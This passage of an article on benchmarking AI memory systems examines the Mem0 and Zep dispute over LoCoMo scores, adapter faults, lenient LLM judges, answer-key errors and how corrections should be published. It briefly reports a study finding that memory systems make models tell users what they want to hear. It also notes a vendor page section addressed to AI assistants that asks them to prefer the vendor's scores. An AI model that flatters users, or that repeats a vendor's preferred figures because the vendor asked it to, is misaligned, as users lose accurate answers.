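| MemBox | 63.2% | 56.4% | −6.8 |
| MemoryOS | 60.8% | 63.2% | +2.4 |
| GAM | 60.2% | 61.4% | +1.2 |

When each system uses its own embedding model, EverMemOS overtakes TiMem for first place, O-Mem drops from second to fourth, and MemBox drops from fifth to last. Neither column shows every system at its best. If each system keeps the better of its two scores, EverMemOS, TiMem and O-Mem are within 1.1 points of one another. O-Mem's 6.2-point deficit in the second column therefore comes mostly from the embedding model it ships with. The deficit matters to someone about to install O-Mem, but it is little evidence about the rest of the system's design.

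A comparison should report both scores when possible. The difference between them shows how much a developer can gain by changing the defaults. If the budget allows only one run, the column heading should show which kind it was.

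## Publishing and correcting a comparison: the Mem0 and Zep dispute

The makers of Mem0 and Zep have argued since 2025 about how well Zep does on LoCoMo. Their published scores for Zep range from 58.44% to 94.7%. The argument began over an adapter that may have mishandled speakers and dates.

### Four scores for Zep

Chhikara and colleagues, who build Mem0, published the first score in April 2025. Their paper reported 65.99% for Zep, 66.88% for Mem0 and 68.44% for Mem0's graph version. They tested Zep's hosted platform and wrote that they had preserved timestamps "alongside conversational content".

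Zep replied in a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, with three objections to Mem0's adapter. The adapter had given both speakers the user role, so Zep's software probably processed them as a single user whose identity changed with every message. It had appended the timestamps to the messages instead of putting them in Zep's `created_at` field. It had also run Zep's searches one after another instead of in parallel. Running searches in sequence takes longer but shouldn't change what they find, so only the first two faults could have lowered Zep's accuracy.

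Zep first claimed a score of about 84%. According to the software vendor Atlan, Mem0 corrected this to 58.44%, attributing the difference to the adversarial questions, and Zep countered with 75.14%. Mem0 posted its rebuttal as an issue in Zep's GitHub repository. In its blog post, Zep now reports 75.14% and admits an error in how it calculated the earlier score.

### The arithmetic of the fifth category

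LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions are its category 5, and Zep's post says that both companies exclude them. A score comes out too high if the harness drops these questions from the total but still counts the correct answers to them:

score = (correct in categories 1–4 + correct in category 5) / 1,540

A score of 84% means about 1,294 correct answers. For each corrected score, the table shows how many of those answers would have to come from category 5.

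| Corrected score | Correct in categories 1–4 | Needed from category 5 | Share of the 446 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.44% (Mem0's figure) | 900 | 394 | 88% |
| 75.14% (Zep's figure) | 1,157 | 137 | 31% |

Both rows are possible. Counting category 5 in the denominator as well as the numerator would not produce 84%, because even with all 446 of its answers right, the scores would be only 67.8% and 80.7%. So if the answers stayed the same, the 84% most likely came from a mismatch between numerator and denominator.

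Other systems do well in this category. AutoMem got 95.74%, and Hebb Mind, another competing system, lists 88.3% on its results page, *LoCoMo*. These scores make the first row somewhat more believable. If that row is right, Zep's 75.14% came from new answers and not just a corrected sum. A count of correct answers in each category would have settled the question.

Category 5 can't explain the gap between 58.44% and 75.14%, which is about 257 questions, if both scores leave it out.

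### What each rerun changed

Zep reran only its own system and took every other score in its charts from Mem0's paper. It claimed to beat Mem0 by 10%, which is a relative difference. Zep scored 75.14% and Mem0's graph version scored 68.44%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

Zep's new score is 9.15 points higher than the one in Mem0's paper, a difference of about 141 questions. Zep says the lower score was "likely a direct consequence" of the adapter's faults. But the new run changed both the roles and the timestamps, and the product version, search settings or prompts may have changed too. And if Mem0 calculated its 58.44% figure from Zep's own run, the adapter that Zep calls correct scored about 7.5 points below the one it calls faulty.

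Rerunning the full-conversation arm would have helped show whether the answering and judging stages matched those in Mem0's paper. Memori Labs, another vendor, did publish a score for this arm.

| Scores published by | Zep | Mem0 | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 65.99% | 66.88% | 72.90% |
| Memori Labs | 79.09% | 62.47% | 87.52% |

In the second row, Zep's score is 13.1 points higher and the full conversation's score is 14.6 points higher. Most of Zep's apparent improvement could therefore come from a better answering model or a more lenient judge. Mem0's score is 4.4 points lower, so Mem0's adapter is the one to check in this comparison.

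Four runs would separate the effects of the two faults that could affect accuracy: one with the original adapter, one with only the roles repaired, one with only the timestamps repaired, and one with both repaired. Each run needs a fresh ingestion, and everything else has to stay the same. Suppose repairing the roles alone adds 2 points, repairing the timestamps alone adds 5, and repairing both adds 9. The extra 2 points appear only when both are repaired, because each fault limits the gain from repairing the other.

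The alleged fault in the searches needs a separate timing test. In Mem0's paper, 95% of Zep's searches finished within 0.778 seconds. Zep measured 0.632 seconds, but from an Amazon data center, so the network may account for some of the difference. Timing both kinds of search from one machine would remove that doubt.

### Scores that others could not reproduce

Letta, the company behind the memory system MemGPT, has also questioned the MemGPT result in Mem0's paper. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), it says it couldn't find a way to load LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without major changes to the code. Mem0 did not answer Letta's requests for an explanation.

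Chhikara and colleagues probably copied the MemGPT row in their table from an earlier publication. They list MemGPT among previously benchmarked methods and give it word-overlap scores but no score from the LLM judge. A note in the table citing the source of these scores would have prevented the misunderstanding.

Letta also reported 74.0% for a simple agent that searched conversations stored as files, 5.5 points above Mem0's graph version. The agent could rewrite its query, search again and decide when to stop, so the score reflects the agent as much as the storage. Letta says that comparing agent frameworks with memory tools is like comparing apples and oranges.

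Mem0's team reran A-Mem with the temperature set to zero. F1 was between 2.9 and 11.3 points below the published figures in the four question categories. Mem0's paper prints both sets of scores, so readers can see the disagreement.

Hebb Mind argues that Mem0's newer score of 91.6% doesn't reproduce, citing two reports from Mem0's issue tracker. One user ran Mem0's evaluation, got a score of about 0.20, and attributed it to the platform stamping memories with the current date instead of the dataset's dates. Another got results "significantly lower" than those in Mem0's 2025 paper. This second report is weak evidence about the newer score, because Mem0 changed its algorithm in April 2026.

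### The latest scores from each company

Both companies now report much higher scores. The table compares Zep's *Agent memory built for production* with Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard*.

| Benchmark | System | On Zep's page | On Mem0's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Zep | 94.7% | 94.7% ("claimed") |
| LoCoMo | Mem0 | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| LongMemEval | Zep | 90.2% | 71.2% |
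| LongMemEval | Mem0 | 90.4% | 94.4% |

Zep reports that the two systems are practically tied on LongMemEval, while Mem0 reports a 23-point lead for its own system. Zep's page uses a Mem0 result with the 50 highest-ranked memories, but Mem0 normally reports results with 200. Mem0's leaderboard uses an older Zep score, judged by GPT-4o.

Zep says that both systems had the same answering prompts and judge. But its LoCoMo figures for Mem0, 91.6% accuracy and 6,956 tokens of context, are identical to those Mem0 published in April 2026, so Zep may have copied them rather than running Mem0 itself. Mem0's figures also come from its hosted platform, which has optimizations that the open-source version lacks. Mem0 warns on its leaderboard that none of the numbers there share the same models, judge and retrieval settings, so sorting them doesn't produce a ranking.

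The category names are also unreliable. The overall scores in Mem0's 2025 paper only add up if "open-domain" means the category with 841 questions. Its April 2026 scores only add up if that category is called "single-hop" and "open-domain" means one with 96 questions. Mem0's "open-domain" scores of 72.93% in 2025 and 76.0% in 2026 therefore cover different questions. Mem0's current pages also give different scores for multi-hop questions, with 95.4 in *Benchmarking Token Efficient Memory Algorithm* and 91.3 in its documentation.

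The ranking can also change within a single harness. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) tested both systems on LoCoMo with two answering models. On one of its three measures, Mem0 led Zep 27.35 to 7.92 with GPT-4.1 but trailed 11.58 to 18.84 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It would be worth tracing some of Zep's answers before trusting either result, because a memory system rarely does so much better with a weaker model.

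### Wrong reference answers and a lenient judge

In *We audited LoCoMo*, Penfield Labs found 99 wrong reference answers among LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. Twenty-four of the errors are about who said something.

In another error, the answer key resolves "last Saturday", said on a Thursday, to a Sunday. The question about when Melanie ran her charity race has this form. A system that correctly answered 20 May 2023 would lose the mark if the key said 21 May.

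Errors in the answer key can affect systems unequally, even though every system is scored against the same key. A system that keeps the speakers apart may be marked wrong on all 24 questions about speakers, while one that mixes them up may be marked correct on some. The 0.89-point gap between Mem0 and Zep in the 2025 paper is about 14 questions, so these errors alone could have created it or hidden a larger one.

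Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini with the prompts used in published evaluations, by writing a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers.

If p is the share of answers that are really correct and a is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

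observed score = p + a(1 − p)

When a is the same for both systems, the judge shrinks any real gap between them but doesn't create one where none exists. At a = 0.63, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 3.7 points. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far when it says that score differences below 63% are not interpretable.

The judge probably accepts a smaller share of real systems' wrong answers, because Penfield Labs wrote its wrong answers to seem correct. If the judge in Mem0's paper had accepted 63% of wrong answers, every setup tested would have scored at least 63%, but one that used plain retrieval scored 36.84%.

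The greater danger is that the judge may accept a larger share of wrong answers from one system than from another. Two systems that each answer 60% of questions correctly would score 64.4% and 85.2% if the judge accepted 11% of the first system's wrong answers, which are specific, and 63% of the second's, which are vague. An adapter that loses names and dates tends to produce vague answers, so a lenient judge can hide that fault.

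Judge prompts also differ in strictness. Hebb Mind scored one set of its answers with two judge prompts and got 73.8% with its own prompt and 77.9% with Mem0's. Mem0's prompt accepts a date up to 14 days off and a list with only one correct item. It would accept 25 May, the session date, as the date of Melanie's race. It would also accept a correct date when the answer key is off by a day.

Leniency of this kind may explain how Zep scored 94.7%, when Penfield Labs thinks a perfect system could score at most 93.6%. At least 17 of the Zep answers marked correct must be to questions that Penfield Labs judged faulty in its audit.

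Zep had already complained in 2025 about wrong speakers, ambiguous questions and missing image details in LoCoMo, which partly supports the audit. Hebb Mind has responded to the audit by making retrieval recall its headline figure, since recall needs no judge, but recall still depends on LoCoMo's evidence labels. On its leaderboard, Mem0 lists LoCoMo's modest length and lack of questions about updated facts as limitations, but no problems with the answer key.

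Penfield Labs has published its list of all 99 errors, so anyone with saved answers can report two scores, one on all 1,540 questions and one on the 1,441 that the audit didn't fault. If a system leads only in the first score, its lead depends on the questions the audit faulted.

### What to publish with the scores

Each item in the table would have answered a question that the dispute left open or made hard to answer.

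| Publish | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The adapter code, fixed to one version | Which roles did the speakers have, and where did the dates go? |
| Product versions, run dates and whether the product was hosted | Did a rerun test the same product? |
| Exact model names, settings and both prompts | Did one side have an easier judge? |
| The retrieved text, final prompt, reply and mark for every question | Did the search or the answering model fail? |
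| Correct, wrong, failed and excluded questions, by category number | Did category 5 enter the score? |
| The number of ingestions and repeated runs, with the spread of scores | Is the gap larger than the noise? |
| The origin of every score that the authors copied | Did anyone actually run MemGPT? |

Mem0 and Zep both put evaluation code online, and Mem0's code probably helped Zep make such specific objections. But readers also need the saved results to check what happened in a particular run. *MemMachine* (2026) recommends fixing the code version, recording the model versions and provider settings, and saving the raw output for every question. It compares its own system with a fresh run of Mem0, Zep's published scores and LangMem's scores from Mem0's evaluation. The comparison mixes sources, but the paper identifies where each number came from.

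A model name may not identify the exact model tested. AutoMem warns that "gpt-4o" is a rolling alias, so OpenAI can change the model behind it, and recommends a dated version instead. A hosted memory system can also change under the same name, and often the person running the test can record only the date of the run.

Raw counts make mistakes in the total easy to spot. CortexDB, for example, reports its LongMemEval score as 469 out of 500. If Zep had published counts for its 84%, readers could have seen whether it had counted correct answers from 1,986 questions but divided by 1,540.

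A few projects already publish results in this much detail. pgmnemo, a PostgreSQL memory extension, publishes its raw search results and the commands to reproduce them, even though its LongMemEval recall of 0.933 is below the 0.982 of its own BM25 baseline. Supermemory published benchmark runs in November 2026, and anyone can read every question in them.

### Asking maintainers to review the adapter

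Zep's developers could probably have spotted the problems with roles and timestamps within minutes if Mem0 had shown them the adapter before publishing. Zep is now in a similar dispute with the AI company Writer, whose study found that memory systems make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophancy is a design choice*, Zep objects that Writer's prompt told the model to answer "solely" from retrieved memories.

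The drawback is that maintainers can use a review to tune their product to the test. In Zep's results, as quoted by Mem0, Zep's LoCoMo score ranges from 62% to 83% depending on the configuration. A maintainer who asks for the highest-scoring configuration may be correcting an unfair choice or just trying to win.

Much of this tuning happens anyway on a public benchmark. Mem0, for example, says in its documentation that its open-domain performance on LoCoMo is "actively being tuned". The invitation is usually worth making, because a review adds little to the risk of tuning and a wrong role or date field can ruin the comparison. The risk is greater on a private benchmark.

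To make the review safer, the evaluator can send every maintainer the adapter and a few invented conversations, but no test questions, with the same deadline for all. It also helps to set the amount of retrieved text beforehand. The evaluator can then accept changes that correct a departure from the product's public documentation, such as dates in the wrong field. Results from changes that only raise the score belong in a separate column for tuned systems. The report should list the requested changes and the scores before and after them, and name any maintainer who didn't reply.

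### What a correction should state

In a notice on its post, Zep admits the mistake and gives the new score, but not the old score, the date of the correction or what the error was. Readers have to reconstruct all three from other people's accounts. A second notice on the post, announcing a newer score of 80%, is dated December 9, 2015, nearly ten years before Mem0's paper.

A useful correction can still be short. Here is an invented one for the adapter that dropped most of Iris's messages:

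> **Correction, 12 March 2026.** We reported 65.0% for system A and 78.0% for system B. Our adapter for A had dropped most messages from the second speaker, which affected about 250 of the 1,540 questions. We repaired it, reloaded all ten conversations and reran both systems with the same models and prompts. A now scores 77.1% and B 78.2%. We withdraw our statement that B is more accurate. The old results, the new results and the code change are below.

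The authors should state in the correction notice whether they reran the systems or only re-marked saved answers. Re-marking is enough to fix a scoring error, but if messages never reached the memory system, the authors have to rerun it. If the fault was in shared code, they have to correct the results for every arm of the comparison, including any whose scores they were happy with.

A new product version calls for an update to published scores rather than a correction. On a page that includes a section addressed to AI assistants, Mem0 asks readers to prefer its current scores, including 92.5 on LoCoMo, over any others they find. The 66.88% in the 2025 paper is still the score for the version Mem0 tested then, so both scores should stay available with their dates and versions.

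Old scores also remain in other people's tables. Mem0 notes on its leaderboard that a competitor still lists Mem0 at 66.9%, which matches its older algorithm's score, while the same leaderboard lists Zep at 71.2% on LongMemEval. Authors who correct a score should tell anyone they know has copied the old one.
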